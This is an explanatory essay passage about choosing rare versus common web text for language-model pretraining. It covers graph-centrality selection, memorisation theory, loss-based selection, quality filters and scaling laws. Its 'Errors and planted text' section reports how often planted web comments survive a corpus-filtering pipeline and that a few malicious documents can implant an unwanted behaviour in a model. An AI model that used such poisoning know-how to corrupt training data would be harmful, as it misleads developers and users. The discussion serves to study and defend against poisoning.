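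That doesn't mean obscure pages are better. Craw4LLM looked for pages that resembled good training text, whether or not their contents were rare, and it still found them by following links, so it wouldn't have found the radio page either. All 900 million pages came from a search engine's central index, which had presumably already left out much of the little-linked web. The method worked because good pages tended to link to other good pages, so a useful page without such links would still be hard to find.

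### An experiment with central and peripheral sites

Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) tested the value of little-linked sites more directly in *Hubs or Fringes*. Their method, WebGraphMix, chooses training text by its host's position in the web graph. They trained models on different selections and compared them. They expected central hosts to teach widely reusable patterns and peripheral hosts to supply specialised, long-tail knowledge.

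The researchers started from Common Crawl pages that others had already cleaned and deduplicated, and matched each page to its host in a 2023–24 Common Crawl graph of 13.9 million hosts and 439.6 million links. They gave each page its host's score and discarded about 5% of the documents because their hosts weren't in the graph.

They scored the hosts in two main ways. Betweenness centrality measures how often a host lies on the shortest route between two others:

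*c*_B(*v*) = Σ *σ*(*s*, *t* | *v*) / *σ*(*s*, *t*)

The sum runs over all pairs of other hosts *s* and *t*. *σ*(*s*, *t*) is the number of shortest routes from *s* to *t*, and *σ*(*s*, *t* | *v*) is the number of those that pass through *v*. A host with a high score connects parts of the web that would otherwise have little connection.

Katz centrality gives a host credit for links from hosts that score well themselves:

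*c*_K(*v*) = *η* × Σ *c*_K(*u*) + *τ*

The sum runs over the hosts *u* that link to *v*. Every host gets the base score *τ*, and *η* sets how much of its score a host passes on through each link. *η* must be below 1/*λ*, where *λ* is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, or the scores would grow without limit as they passed repeatedly around loops of links.

The table gives both measures for the five-site example, with *η* = 0.5 and *τ* = 1. The betweenness scores are plain counts of routes, without the scaling that researchers apply to large graphs.

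| Site | Incoming links | Harmonic | Katz | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 2 | 3.00 | 3.78 | 3 |
| Newspaper | 1 | 2.17 | 2.89 | 0 |
| Radio club | 2 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 5 |
| Parts shop | 1 | 1.50 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Collector | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Harmonic and Katz centrality put the sites in the same order. Betweenness ranks the club first, because the shop and the collector can reach the rest of the web only through it. The newspaper scores 0 because no shortest route between two other sites passes through it, so on this measure it looks as peripheral as the collector.

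Both scores take little computing power to calculate. Katz centrality took less than three hours on one Nvidia H100, a chip for AI computing, and betweenness took less than six hours on four. The researchers then filled a fixed token budget with text from the highest-scoring hosts, the lowest-scoring hosts, or a mixture with 25%, 50% or 75% of the text from the high scorers. They trained models with 412 million parameters on about 8 billion tokens and models with 1.4 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens, keeping the rest of the training the same.

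Choosing the hosts with the highest eigenvector centrality, a measure closely related to PageRank, gave slightly worse results than random sampling (39.6% against 39.8%).

### What each part of the web taught

The table shows the accuracy of the larger models, in percent, on 23 tests in five groups. The first row is for a random sample of the same collection. The quality filter is the classifier that Yu and colleagues used to steer their crawler.

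| Training text | Common sense | Comprehension | Knowledge | Reasoning | Language | All 23 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 57.3 | 37.9 | 34.2 | 19.0 | 39.9 | 39.8 |
| Central, by betweenness | 56.7 | 37.1 | 33.9 | 19.9 | 39.2 | 39.4 |
| Peripheral, by betweenness | 57.4 | 36.9 | 35.4 | 19.8 | 39.5 | 40.0 |
| Central, by Katz | 56.1 | 35.5 | 34.4 | 20.4 | 39.1 | 39.2 |
| Peripheral, by Katz | 57.8 | 38.6 | 35.3 | 20.2 | 40.2 | 40.5 |
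| Half central, half peripheral | 59.5 | 39.4 | 35.4 | 21.4 | 40.2 | 41.4 |
| Quality filter | 59.8 | 38.1 | 38.9 | 20.7 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| Quality filter and half-and-half mix | 60.8 | 42.6 | 39.7 | 22.6 | 41.9 | 43.8 |

Peripheral text did slightly better than central text on both measures, and central text alone did slightly worse than a random sample. In the crawling experiment, favouring well-linked pages also did worse than choosing at random. Central hosts helped most with reasoning, where selecting them by Katz centrality added 1.4 points, but peripheral hosts added nearly as much. When hosts were ranked by betweenness, equal shares of central and peripheral text did better than either kind alone.

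The knowledge group is the best place to look for the benefit of rare text. Peripheral hosts raised the group's average by 1.2 points when selected by betweenness and 1.1 when selected by Katz, while the quality filter raised it by 4.7. A developer who can use only peripheral hosts or the quality filter should use the filter.

The 1.2-point gain is weak evidence of factual learning, because nearly half of it came from a test of logic puzzles from the American law school admission exam. On *Jeopardy!* questions, which test recall of general knowledge, the model trained on hosts ranked as peripheral by betweenness scored 14.5%, and the one trained on random text scored 15.3%. The score was 26.8% with the quality filter and 13.0% with the half-and-half mix.

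Katz centrality provides better support for the claim. The model trained on the hosts it ranks as peripheral scored 16.5% on *Jeopardy!* questions. On completing facts from Wikidata, that model scored 61.2%, compared with 58.9% for random text and 60.2% for the quality filter. But the model trained on central hosts scored 60.8%, so the gain may have little to do with being at the edge of the web. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the peripheral model scored 25.0% and the model trained on quality-filtered text scored 23.7%, but guessing among the four answers would give 25%.

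### How much of the gain is noise

Badoni and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. Two training runs on different random samples of the same text usually score somewhat differently, so without repeats it is hard to tell whether a one-point gain is luck. Some of the tests are also very small. Scores on one move in steps of 3.1 points, which implies that it has only 32 questions, yet it counts as much towards the average as tests with thousands.

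The half-and-half mix beats random text by an average of 1.6 points across the 23 tests, but more than half of that gain comes from three of them: a commonsense quiz, the logic puzzles and a task of closing brackets in the right order. Across the other 20 tests, the average gain is 0.8 points.

The improvement over the quality filter is even more concentrated in a few tests. Adding centrality to the filter raised the average by 1.5 points, and about 60% of that came from two tests on which the filter-only model had done unusually badly. On one of these, a set of yes-or-no questions, it scored 50.8%, barely better than guessing. On the five tests in the knowledge group other than the logic puzzles, the combination averaged 42.6% and the filter alone 42.7%. After quality filtering, choosing text by its place in the web graph added nothing measurable to the models' factual knowledge.

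All 18 combinations of centrality and quality tried at this size beat the quality filter alone, by between 0.5 and 1.5 points, which is some evidence of a real effect. So many wins would be very unlikely if each comparison were an independent coin toss. However, all 18 were compared with the same filter-only model, and if that model scored low by chance, every combination would look good against it. The 18 models' scores on the commonsense quiz also varied widely, from 20.2% to 38.2%.

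The way the researchers combined the two scores is another reason for doubt. They first converted each score *s* to exp(*s* − *s*_max), where *s*_max is the highest score. Facebook has the highest betweenness, at 0.198, and most hosts score less than 0.00001. If the researchers applied the published formula to the raw scores, nearly every host would end up with the same value, about 0.82, and the ranking would depend almost entirely on the quality score. The "central" and "peripheral" halves would then contain much the same pages. It is unclear from the results whether this happened. All nine larger models trained on text selected by quality and Katz centrality scored between 43.0% and 43.2%, which is consistent with the selections being nearly identical. At the smaller model size, though, high-quality central text did much better than high-quality peripheral text, so the two selections must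 have differed there.

Centrality barely helped the smaller models. Random text averaged 32.5%, and the best mixture scored 32.6%. The half-and-half mix by betweenness, the best setting for the larger models, scored 31.5%. Choosing high-quality text from peripheral hosts gave 30.0% to 30.5%, while the quality filter alone gave 34.5%.

Badoni and colleagues suggest that smaller models have less capacity to use what the different parts of the web offer, and that the gains may continue to grow with size. This is possible, and would fit Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models recall rarer material. But results from two model sizes can't establish a trend, especially when the best setting at one size does worse than the baseline at the other.

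### What the experiment leaves out

The larger models trained on 28 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what Microsoft used for its trillion-parameter model. A model that answers only 15% of *Jeopardy!* questions still has plenty of common knowledge to learn, but the claim about rare text concerns models that have already learned it. The experiment therefore can't show how peripheral text would affect a frontier model. The effect could be larger, because common text has less left to add, or smaller, because a developer training on trillions of tokens has probably already used most of the good peripheral pages.

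The most obscure sites were largely absent. The graph had 13.9 million hosts, while each of Common Crawl's 2026 releases with published counts has at least 235 million, so it probably left out most hosts with only a few links. The discarded 5% of documents came from hosts missing from the graph, some of which may have been the kind of site the researchers wanted to study. Common Crawl had also collected the remaining pages using priorities that favour hosts with high harmonic centrality. Even the experiment's "peripheral" text therefore came from hosts connected well enough for Common Crawl to find and visit them.

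A host that links to nobody also has a betweenness of zero, however many sites link to it, because no route can pass through it. Every page inherits its host's score, so a page can score high without being well known. A Facebook post that nobody has ever linked to counts as some of the most central text on the web. The ten hosts with the highest betweenness include Facebook, Google and YouTube, but also toptohigh.com and articlement.com, which both rank above English Wikipedia. Their sample pages are a generic piece about business marketing and an advertisement for a car service in Denver.

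The contents of the lowest-scoring hosts vary just as much. One belongs to a Stockholm company that produces dance films, and few other sites are likely to name its board members. Another holds the rules of a raffle in the Canadian town of Walkerton. The lowest scorer offers five tips for healthy travel, which many other sites also offer. The researchers' examples show that these hosts hold both rare facts and familiar advice, but the researchers didn't measure the proportions. Someone could estimate them with the document counts that Kandpal and colleagues used, by checking how many other pages state the same facts.

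## Telling useful rare text from noise

Developers need some test other than rarity to find useful rare text. A string of twenty random letters has almost certainly never appeared on the web before, so by frequency it is as rare as a radio collector's note about a faulty capacitor. A crawl of obscure pages also brings in a lot of noise, such as spam, broken menus, garbled scans and mistakes that only one person ever made.

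### When one example is worth memorising

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) worked out when a program has to memorise examples that appear only once in its training data. The theory concerns programs that sort examples into classes, such as photographs into birds and planes. Each class contains many subgroups, like penguins or birds photographed from below, and most subgroups are rare. A program may do no better than chance on a subgroup missing from its training data, but a single example can be enough for it to classify the rest of that subgroup correctly.

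Suppose there are *n* training examples, and call an example a singleton if no other example comes from its subgroup. Feldman proves that

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × *M*

*M* is the expected number of singletons that the program still gets wrong after training on them. The cost of each one is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(*n*−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(*n*−1)]

Here α is a subgroup's frequency, meaning the chance that the next example comes from it, and E is an average over the possible frequencies. The fraction is the expected frequency of a subgroup that has appeared exactly once in *n* examples. A program that fails to learn such a subgroup therefore gets, on average, that share of its future answers wrong.

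In Feldman's numerical example, 50,000 training examples come from 50,000 subgroups that follow Zipf's law. τ₁ is then about 0.47/*n*, so the subgroup behind an average singleton supplies about one in every 106,000 future examples. Guessing on one singleton would therefore add very few errors, but about 17% of the training examples are singletons. A program that chose among ten classes and guessed on all the singletons would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible program, which is about 15%.

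The bound matters only if the tail includes subgroups with a frequency of about 1/*n*, rare enough to appear once and common enough to come up again. If every singleton came from a subgroup that almost never recurs, τ₁ would be close to zero and a program could ignore them all. One example isn't enough to determine which kind of subgroup it came from, so the most accurate program memorises both kinds. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, mislabelled or poor examples are likewise statistically indistinguishable from useful examples of rare groups during training.

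Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the theory on collections of images and found that removing the memorised examples from the training data made models significantly less accurate. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that memorised rare examples may help a model combine features.

The theory differs from the singleton error bound of Kalai and colleagues, which concerns facts the corpus never states. It applies only partly to language models because it assumes that a program can memorise every singleton without losing anything else, while a language model has limited storage and forgets. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed junk into their training text, their models stored far fewer of the rare facts. If a language model tried to memorise every odd page, the useless ones would use up storage it needs for other things, so developers have good reason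 to sort the pages first.

### Hard examples and easy ones

One way to sort examples is by difficulty. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, asked which examples to keep when there are more than a program needs. They analysed a perceptron, a very simple program that splits points into two classes with a flat boundary. A "teacher" boundary labels random points, and a "student" tries to recover the boundary from them. Each point has a margin,

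*m* = *y* × (*J* · *x*)

where *x* is the point's position, *y* is its label (+1 or −1) and *J* is the direction that a briefly trained student has learned. If *J* is (1, 0), a point at (3, 1) with the label +1 has a margin of 3, and a point at (0.2, 5) with the same label has a margin of 0.2. The first is easy because it lies far from the boundary, and the second is hard because it lies close to it.

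With many examples per parameter, the student did better when trained on the hardest points than on a random selection of the same size. With few, the hardest points were worse than a random selection and the easiest were best. Easy points show roughly where the boundary runs, while hard points show its exact position, which helps only a student that has already learned the rough position. The same switch appeared in an image-recognition model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

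The theory also predicts that, with random examples, the perceptron's error falls in proportion to one over their number. Keeping a fixed share of hard examples would improve on this only for a while. If the developer keeps a smaller share as the pool grows, the error can fall exponentially.

This theory comes closer than any other in this area to the claim that unusual material gains value as common material piles up. But hard examples need not be rare, and the theory assumes a teacher that labels every point correctly, so its hard examples are never mislabelled. On the web, the text that a model predicts worst includes random characters and typing errors. Even on ImageNet, a large and fairly clean set of labelled photographs, most of the ten measures of difficulty that Sorscher and colleagues tried did poorly.

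Later theory is more cautious. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that ranking examples by a score is generally unsuitable when a developer keeps about 30% or less of the data. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) considers rules that judge examples by correctness as well as difficulty. Whether such a rule beats training on all the data depends on dataset size, label quality and the rule's reliability.

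### Subtracting one loss from another

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, found a way to tell useful difficulty from hopeless difficulty. They score each candidate example as

score = loss under the current model − loss under a reference model

The current model is the one in training. The reference model is usually smaller and has already trained on a separate sample that doesn't include the candidate. Its loss estimates how much of the error would remain after a model learned from similar data. The table shows three invented documents, with the typical probability that each loss implies for the actual next token.

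| Document | Current model | Reference model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common text | 1.0 (37%) | 0.9 (41%) | 0.1 |
| Learnable rare text | 4.0 (1.8%) | 1.5 (22%) | 2.5 |
| Gibberish | 7.0 (0.09%) | 6.9 (0.10%) | 0.1 |

The current model already predicts the common text about as well as the reference model does, so more training on it would bring little improvement. Neither model can predict the gibberish, which has the highest loss of the three and would come first in any ranking by difficulty. The rare text is the only one of the three that the reference model can predict and the current model can't yet.

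Mindermann and colleagues drew random batches of examples and trained on the tenth of each batch with the highest scores. Their largest test used a million photographs of clothing from the web, many with wrong labels. Training on the high-scoring examples took 2 passes to match the best accuracy that ordinary training reached in 50, and its final accuracy was 72%, compared with 70% for ordinary training. Choosing examples by high loss alone reached a final accuracy of 65%. In another test, the researchers mislabeled a tenth of the examples, and choosing by high loss picked far more of the mislabeled ones than random selection did.

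Only two of the seven datasets were text, and both were small. On one, where the task was judging whether a sentence is grammatical, the method reached 75% accuracy in 3 passes, while ordinary training took 34 passes.

The choice of reference model largely determines how much rare text is selected. In one experiment, 20 of 100 classes of images supplied 80% of the data, and the method selected somewhat fewer examples from the other 80 classes than random selection would have. The reference model was trained on few examples of those classes, so its loss on them was also high. Mindermann and colleagues consider this a strength, since examples unlike the test data do less to improve average loss. They warn that it could harm minority groups, and suggest training the reference model on a sample that represents every group fairly.

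A reference model trained on an ordinary sample of the web would predict text about 1950s receivers about as poorly as the current model does. The radio collector's page might score 4.0 − 3.8 = 0.2, hardly better than gibberish. Lowering the reference model's loss to 1.5 would require training it on repair manuals and similar notes, so the developer must already have material on the subject. Even that model would have learned only the vocabulary and layout of repair notes. If no other page identifies which capacitor fails, neither model can predict it, and the test cannot distinguish this singleton fact from noise.

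Scoring also takes a lot of computation. A training step takes at least three times as much computation as a single prediction pass, so scoring ten candidates for every one used can take up to 3.3 times as much as the training itself. Developers can spread the scoring over extra machines, but they still have to pay for them. *No Train No Gain* (2023), which retested the method on transformer language models, the type behind today's chatbots, therefore counted the scoring against the training budget in its main comparison. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) uses the same subtraction to choose which past experiences to train on in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from the results of its own actions.

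### How the filters in use work

Developers who sort trillions of tokens mostly use methods that take less computation. The first is a set of fixed rules. *FineWeb2* (2025), a web corpus that covers many languages, keeps only documents of 50 to 100,000 words that contain at least two very common words, such as "the" in English, and no more than one symbol for every ten words. These rules remove a lot of noise, but they would also remove a useful table of capacitor values.

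The second method is a classifier, a small program that scores each document for quality. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented example, built for a public collection of 200 billion Common Crawl documents. Filtering by language, web address and fixed rules first removed about 80% of the documents, and deduplication left 13.7% of the original number. The classifier then kept the best-scoring tenth of those, producing a final corpus of roughly 2.8 billion documents, or 1.4% of the original collection.

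Their classifier uses fastText, a tool that classifies a document almost entirely by the words and pairs of neighbouring words it contains. The researchers trained it on about 400,000 documents, half positive examples and half random web pages. The positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of AI-generated instructions and answers, and from popular posts on r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple language.

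This unusual choice of positive examples worked better than more conventional ones. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 41.0 after training on the text this classifier picked, compared with 35.7 when Wikipedia supplied the positive examples and 37.5 when they came from a mixture of Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. Keeping the top 20% of text instead of the top 10% lowered the best score to 38.7. Li and colleagues also found that people's judgments of quality were of limited use in choosing training text.

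FastText is popular largely because it needs little computing power. *MiniCPM4* (2025) estimates that scoring 15 trillion tokens with a language model would take about 6,000 hours on GPUs. FastText could do it in under 1,000 hours on one server with 80 ordinary processors. *GneissWeb* (2025) reused the DataComp-LM classifier alongside one of its own, so one team's choice of positive examples can shape several corpora.

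*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* explains what such a score measures. An ideal classifier gives document *x* the score

*s*(*x*) = *p*_good(*x*) / (*p*_good(*x*) + *p*_web(*x*))

where *p*_good is the probability of the document among the positive examples and *p*_web is its probability on the web in general. A document nine times likelier among the positive examples scores 0.9, and one nine times likelier on the web scores 0.1. The logarithm of that ratio equals the document's loss under a model of the web minus its loss under a model of the positive examples. The classifier is therefore a cheap relative of the loss-difference test, with a model of simple explanations as its reference.

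This suggests that the filter drops niche text that explains little to a beginner. The radio collector's page is mostly part numbers, voltages and abbreviations, and parish council minutes, old mailing-list threads, parts lists and poems also explain little. The score depends on wording, so an obscure fact would pass in a chatty explanation but probably fail in a terse note. Li and colleagues report that their models were weaker at code and mathematics than at general language tasks, and attribute this to their focus on language understanding.

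*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* measured a related loss of breadth. The researchers trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly selective samples, then tested how well each predicted the classifier's positive examples, ranked by the classifier's own score. Stricter filtering steadily improved prediction of the highest-scoring tenth but sharply worsened prediction of the lowest-scoring tenth, which resembles ordinary web pages. Scores on most benchmark tests still rose because the tests resemble the highest-scoring tenth. The researchers conclude that filters are valuable for removing bad text in bulk, but that developers shouldn't use them to select a tiny elite subset.

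A strict filter can therefore raise a model's test scores while narrowing what it knows. The strongest reason to use one anyway is the size of the gains. In the WebGraphMix experiment, the quality filter raised knowledge scores far more than choosing peripheral sites did.

### What the filters remove

The report on *Olmo 3* (2025), an open family of models, states how much of the corpus each filtering rule removed. Together the rules removed 76%. Length limits alone removed about 40%, and symbol limits another 22%. One rule discards any document with fewer than five sentences. Most very short pages are surely junk, but a page that records one useful observation is short too.

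The clearest evidence that standard filtering rules drop specialised text comes from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The company removed exact copies from 245 billion web pages, leaving 97 billion. It sorted these into mathematics, code, other science and technology, general English, and other languages, and designed separate filters for each group. As a check, it ran the standard rules on the technical web text it had kept. They would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each technical group, in total about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of the unique text in the training mixture.

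Reflection AI judged each filter by its efficiency:

*e* = (average quality of the text kept − average quality of all the text) / share of tokens removed

Suppose a group of pages averages 1.5 on a quality scale from 0 to 4, and a filter that removes 40% of the tokens raises the average to 1.9. The filter's efficiency is the gain in average score divided by the fraction of tokens removed, or 0.4/0.4 = 1. Removing text at random has an expected efficiency of zero. Developers can use this measure to compare mild and harsh filters, but the quality scores come from a prompted language model. If that model gives a useful page of receiver faults a low score, deleting the page counts as an improvement.

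Technical text isn't necessarily rare, since a lecture on calculus may repeat what thousands of other pages say. The figures show that rules designed for ordinary prose reject most of one company's preferred technical text. The figures don't measure how much that text improved the model or how many singleton facts it contained.

Small languages face a similar problem, because a filtering rule that works for English can remove nothing in another language or remove most of its text. *FineWeb2* adjusted its rules for each language, partly because measures such as average word length mean different things in different scripts. Its comparison excluded settings that removed nothing, as well as any setting where a single filter would remove more than 75% of the text in at least one language.

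### How filtering changes the scaling curves

A filter can also look good only because the experiment was small. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, tested this with 23 versions of a web corpus. Fourteen came from filters that removed adult content, garbled text, duplicates, pages with low link scores or sentences of certain lengths. A language model had rewritten some or all of the text in the other nine. The researchers trained more than 2,000 models on these corpora, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters and 100 million to 200 billion tokens, and fitted a curve to each:

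loss = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*

In this formula, *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. α and β measure how quickly the loss falls as *N* and *D* increase, respectively.

Earlier work had mostly treated better data as equivalent to more data, so that only *D* changed. Ardalani and colleagues found that filtering changed all five fitted constants, often in opposite directions. A corpus with a larger β, which makes each added token more useful at scale, usually also had a larger *B*, which raises the loss at every scale.

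Suppose, as an invented example, that one filter gives a data term of 100/*D*^0.20 and another gives 40/*D*^0.16. At a billion tokens the terms are 1.59 and 1.45, so the second filter is better. At a trillion tokens they are 0.40 and 0.48, so the first is better. The curves cross at about 9 billion tokens, and a developer who tested both filters below that size would choose the wrong one for a trillion-token run. Ardalani and colleagues observed frequent crossings like this, and recommend testing filters near the size of the planned training run.

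The ranking of the 14 filters also depended on the test text. Rankings based on the fitted constants for different kinds of text, such as emails, medical papers and computer code, agreed only moderately (correlations of 0.32 to 0.46). A filter that helps a model predict news stories may therefore help little in predicting repair notes.

Their larger claims need caution. They estimate that removing exact duplicates, which cut the corpus to 83% of its size, reduced the computing power needed for a given loss a hundredfold. They also estimate that, at the computing budget of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the best number of tokens per parameter varies up to 182-fold between filters. Llama 3.1 has about 50 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study and trained on 78 times as many tokens. When a fitted curve is extended that far, a small error in its exponent produces a very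 large error in the estimate. The study's evidence for the crossings is stronger than its evidence for these multipliers.

The study also compared pages by PageRank, Google's original measure of how well linked a page is. Pages with high scores gave better results than pages with medium or low scores, but keeping only the high scorers did not beat the unfiltered corpus. Pages missing from the ranking did much better, probably because they were newer. In 2024, Li and colleagues similarly found that keeping only the top 20% of pages by PageRank lowered a model's score from 27.5 to 26.1. Both studies suggest that developers shouldn't discard a page for its lack of links.

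### Errors and planted text

None of these filters checks whether a document is true. This matters little for common facts, because if one page gives the wrong opening year for the Eiffel Tower, thousands of others give the right one, and the model learns the majority answer. But if the radio collector misread a label and named the wrong capacitor, no other page corrects the mistake.

Feldman extended the theory to cover such errors. The loss in accuracy from failing to learn a singleton is scaled down by a confidence margin, the probability that the stated answer is right minus the probability of the most likely alternative. If an obscure site is right 90% of the time and the best alternative has a 5% chance, the margin is 0.85. If the site is right half the time and the best alternative has a 30% chance, the margin is 0.2. Rare text from careless sources can therefore be much less useful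 than its rarity suggests. Memorising still improves expected accuracy in both cases, so even the best possible learner picks up some errors that appear on only one page.

Deliberate errors are a greater risk. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested whether text planted in web page comments would survive the processing that turns a crawl into a corpus. It used the filters from the pipeline behind Olmo 3's training data. Of the pages carrying planted comments, 28.8% passed the fixed rules, 40.4% passed the language filter and 47.1% passed the quality filter. Deduplication made no difference. If each figure refers to the pages that passed the previous stage, about 5.5% got through all three. The fixed rules kept 24% of the whole Olmo 3 pool, so pages with planted comments passed them about as often as ordinary pages.

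*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) similarly warns that malicious actors could exploit weaknesses in another common kind of quality filter to get their material into a corpus. In this kind of filter, a language model scores sample documents for educational value, and a small classifier learns to imitate its scores.

In 2025, researchers from Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute found that a small number of malicious documents in the training corpus was enough to implant an unwanted behaviour in a model, and that this number barely rose with the size of the model and its corpus. This seems at odds with how little models learn from a few mentions of an ordinary fact. A likely explanation is that someone who plants text can repeat the same unusual pattern in every document, and nothing else in the corpus contradicts it.

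Collecting more obscure text with looser filters therefore gives an attacker more chances to plant false text. A developer could reject every claim that no second source supports, but would then also delete every true singleton, including the note about the capacitor. A developer loses less by judging the source. If the collector's site is right about what manuals and other sites also cover, there is some reason to trust its other claims. This works only for sites that make enough checkable statements, and it offers little protection against planted comments, because the page around them may be accurate.

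## How much common text a model still needs

Even a developer who could pick out accurate rare text would have to decide how much of it to use. Computing power limits how many tokens a training run can process, so each token of rare text, such as receiver repair notes, replaces a token of more common text. Theories that treat facts and skills as unconnected imply that a large model should be trained on far more rare text than the web supplies. Experiments in which skills build on one another mostly suggest the opposite.

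### Learning in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that what a model learns comes in separate units, which they call quanta. A unit might be a fact, or a skill such as continuing a numbered list. The model either has a unit or lacks it, and it learns the most common ones first. If a prediction needs the unit of rank *k* with a probability proportional to *k*^−(α+1), then after the model has learned the first *n* units,

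remaining error ∝ *n*^−α

Remaining error here means the error above the floor that would be left if the model had learned everything.

Suppose the frequency exponent, α + 1, is 1.24, so α is 0.24. A model that has learned the 1,000 most common units lacks the unit it needs in about 17% of its predictions. After it has learned the next 9,000, it lacks the unit it needs in 9.6%. Those 9,000 units therefore remove about 42% of the error that remained after the first 1,000.

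Michaud and colleagues also assume that a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn a unit. If that number is 100, a model needs about 2.5 million examples of ordinary text to learn the first 1,000 units and 43 million to learn the first 10,000. A developer who could collect examples of only the 9,000 missing units would need 900,000, about 45 times fewer than the extra 41 million examples of ordinary text. If the assumptions hold, this is a strong argument for rare text.

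The exponent is very uncertain. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those that would change its parameters in similar ways in training. The group sizes gave the estimate of 1.24, which the researchers consider uncertain by at least 0.2. The rate at which loss fell across six Pythia models implies 1.08. With that exponent, learning ten times as many units removes only about 17% of the remaining error.

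Their measurements of Pythia do show the head saturating. Larger models predicted a growing share of tokens almost perfectly, and most of the average loss came from tokens the models gave less than about a one-in-thirty chance. Some of those tokens may need rare knowledge, but others are hard to predict because the text could have continued in many ways.

Other theorists dispute the details. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar power law from more basic assumptions, but in its account models learn the units gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls as training continues. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) studies artificial languages built from nested grammar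 rules. When the task is next-token prediction, rule frequencies affect only the local details of the learning curve, not its overall slope. A power law in a language model's loss is therefore weak evidence that the remaining error lies in rare units.

The most important assumption for choosing training text is that the units are independent. Michaud and colleagues concede that the units may be better thought of as a hierarchy, in which some depend on others.

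### The best mixture if nothing transfers

Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, worked out the best mixture for a learner that gains nothing on one situation by learning another. The learner meets situation *k* with probability *p_k* in use, and a developer chooses the share π_k of training examples that show it. One example is enough to master a situation. After *D* examples, the expected share of situations in use that the learner can handle is

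*L* = 1 − Σ *p_k* (1 − π_k)^*D*

Novikov's example has four situations, which make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of use. The table shows the best training shares, in the same order, and compares the result with two simpler policies.

| Examples | Best training shares | *L*, best shares | *L*, same shares as in use | *L*, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5%, 37.5%, 0%, 0% | 0.613 | 0.575 | 0.438 |
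| 5 | 42.7%, 34.8%, 22.5%, 0% | 0.842 | 0.829 | 0.763 |
| 20 | 28.9%, 27.0%, 24.3%, 19.8% | 0.998 | 0.976 | 0.997 |

A developer with two examples should ignore the rarer half of the situations, but one with twenty should give the rarest situation about four times its natural share. This illustrates the claim about rare text, that a rare example becomes more valuable as the total number of examples grows.

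A frontier corpus is huge, but so is the number of facts it might cover, and models usually need many mentions of each. A developer may still be near the top of the table for the most obscure facts. Novikov adds that dropping rare situations entirely is no longer the best policy if the learner forgets, as language models do. The theoretical model also doesn't account for common knowledge that makes rare knowledge easier to learn.

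### A task that balanced data fails to teach

In *The Power of Power Law* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Wang, Dang and colleagues studied tasks that combine several skills. They trained some models on data in which every skill appeared equally often and others on data in which a few skills were common and most were rare. The models trained on the uneven data did better, even though the tests used all the skills equally, which should have favoured the balanced data.

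To find out why, they studied a much simpler task. Each of *d* skills has a hidden value of +1 or −1. A training example lists *k* skills and gives only the product of their values. If skills A, B and C have the values +1, −1 and −1, the example "A, B, C, B" has the answer −1. The learner starts with random guesses for the values and adjusts them to predict the products better.

Early in training, the adjustment to the guess for skill *j* is roughly proportional to

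*p_j* × *A*^(*k*−1)

Here *p_j* is the skill's frequency, and *A* measures how well all the current guesses agree with the hidden values, weighted by frequency. With 10,000 equally common skills, the random guesses mostly cancel out, and *A* is about 0.01 times the size of a typical guess. If *k* is 4, the formula cubes *A*, so the learner gets almost no signal about which way to move. If the frequencies instead follow a power law with an exponent of 1.5, the most common skill makes up 38% of the data, so much less cancels out and *A* is about 0.42 times the size of a typical guess. Its cube is about 75,000 times larger than with equal frequencies. Even the rarest skill, which appears about 260 times less often than it would if all skills were equally common, gets a starting signal nearly 300 times stronger.

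As the learner gets the common values right, *A* grows and the signal for every other skill gets stronger. The learner is still slow to finish learning rare skills because they seldom appear.

Wang and colleagues prove that when all skills are equally common, standard training methods need at least about *d*^(*k*/2) examples or a comparably large amount of computation. When skill frequencies follow a power law with exponent α above 1, about *d*^(2α) examples are enough. For 1,000 skills (*d*), products of eight (*k*) and an exponent of 1.5, that is a trillion examples with equal frequencies and a billion with the power law, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof guarantees that the power law helps only when *k* is at least about 4α, which is six skills for an exponent of 1.5. Several experiments showed an advantage with only three or four steps, so the power law can also help in cases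 the theorem doesn't cover.

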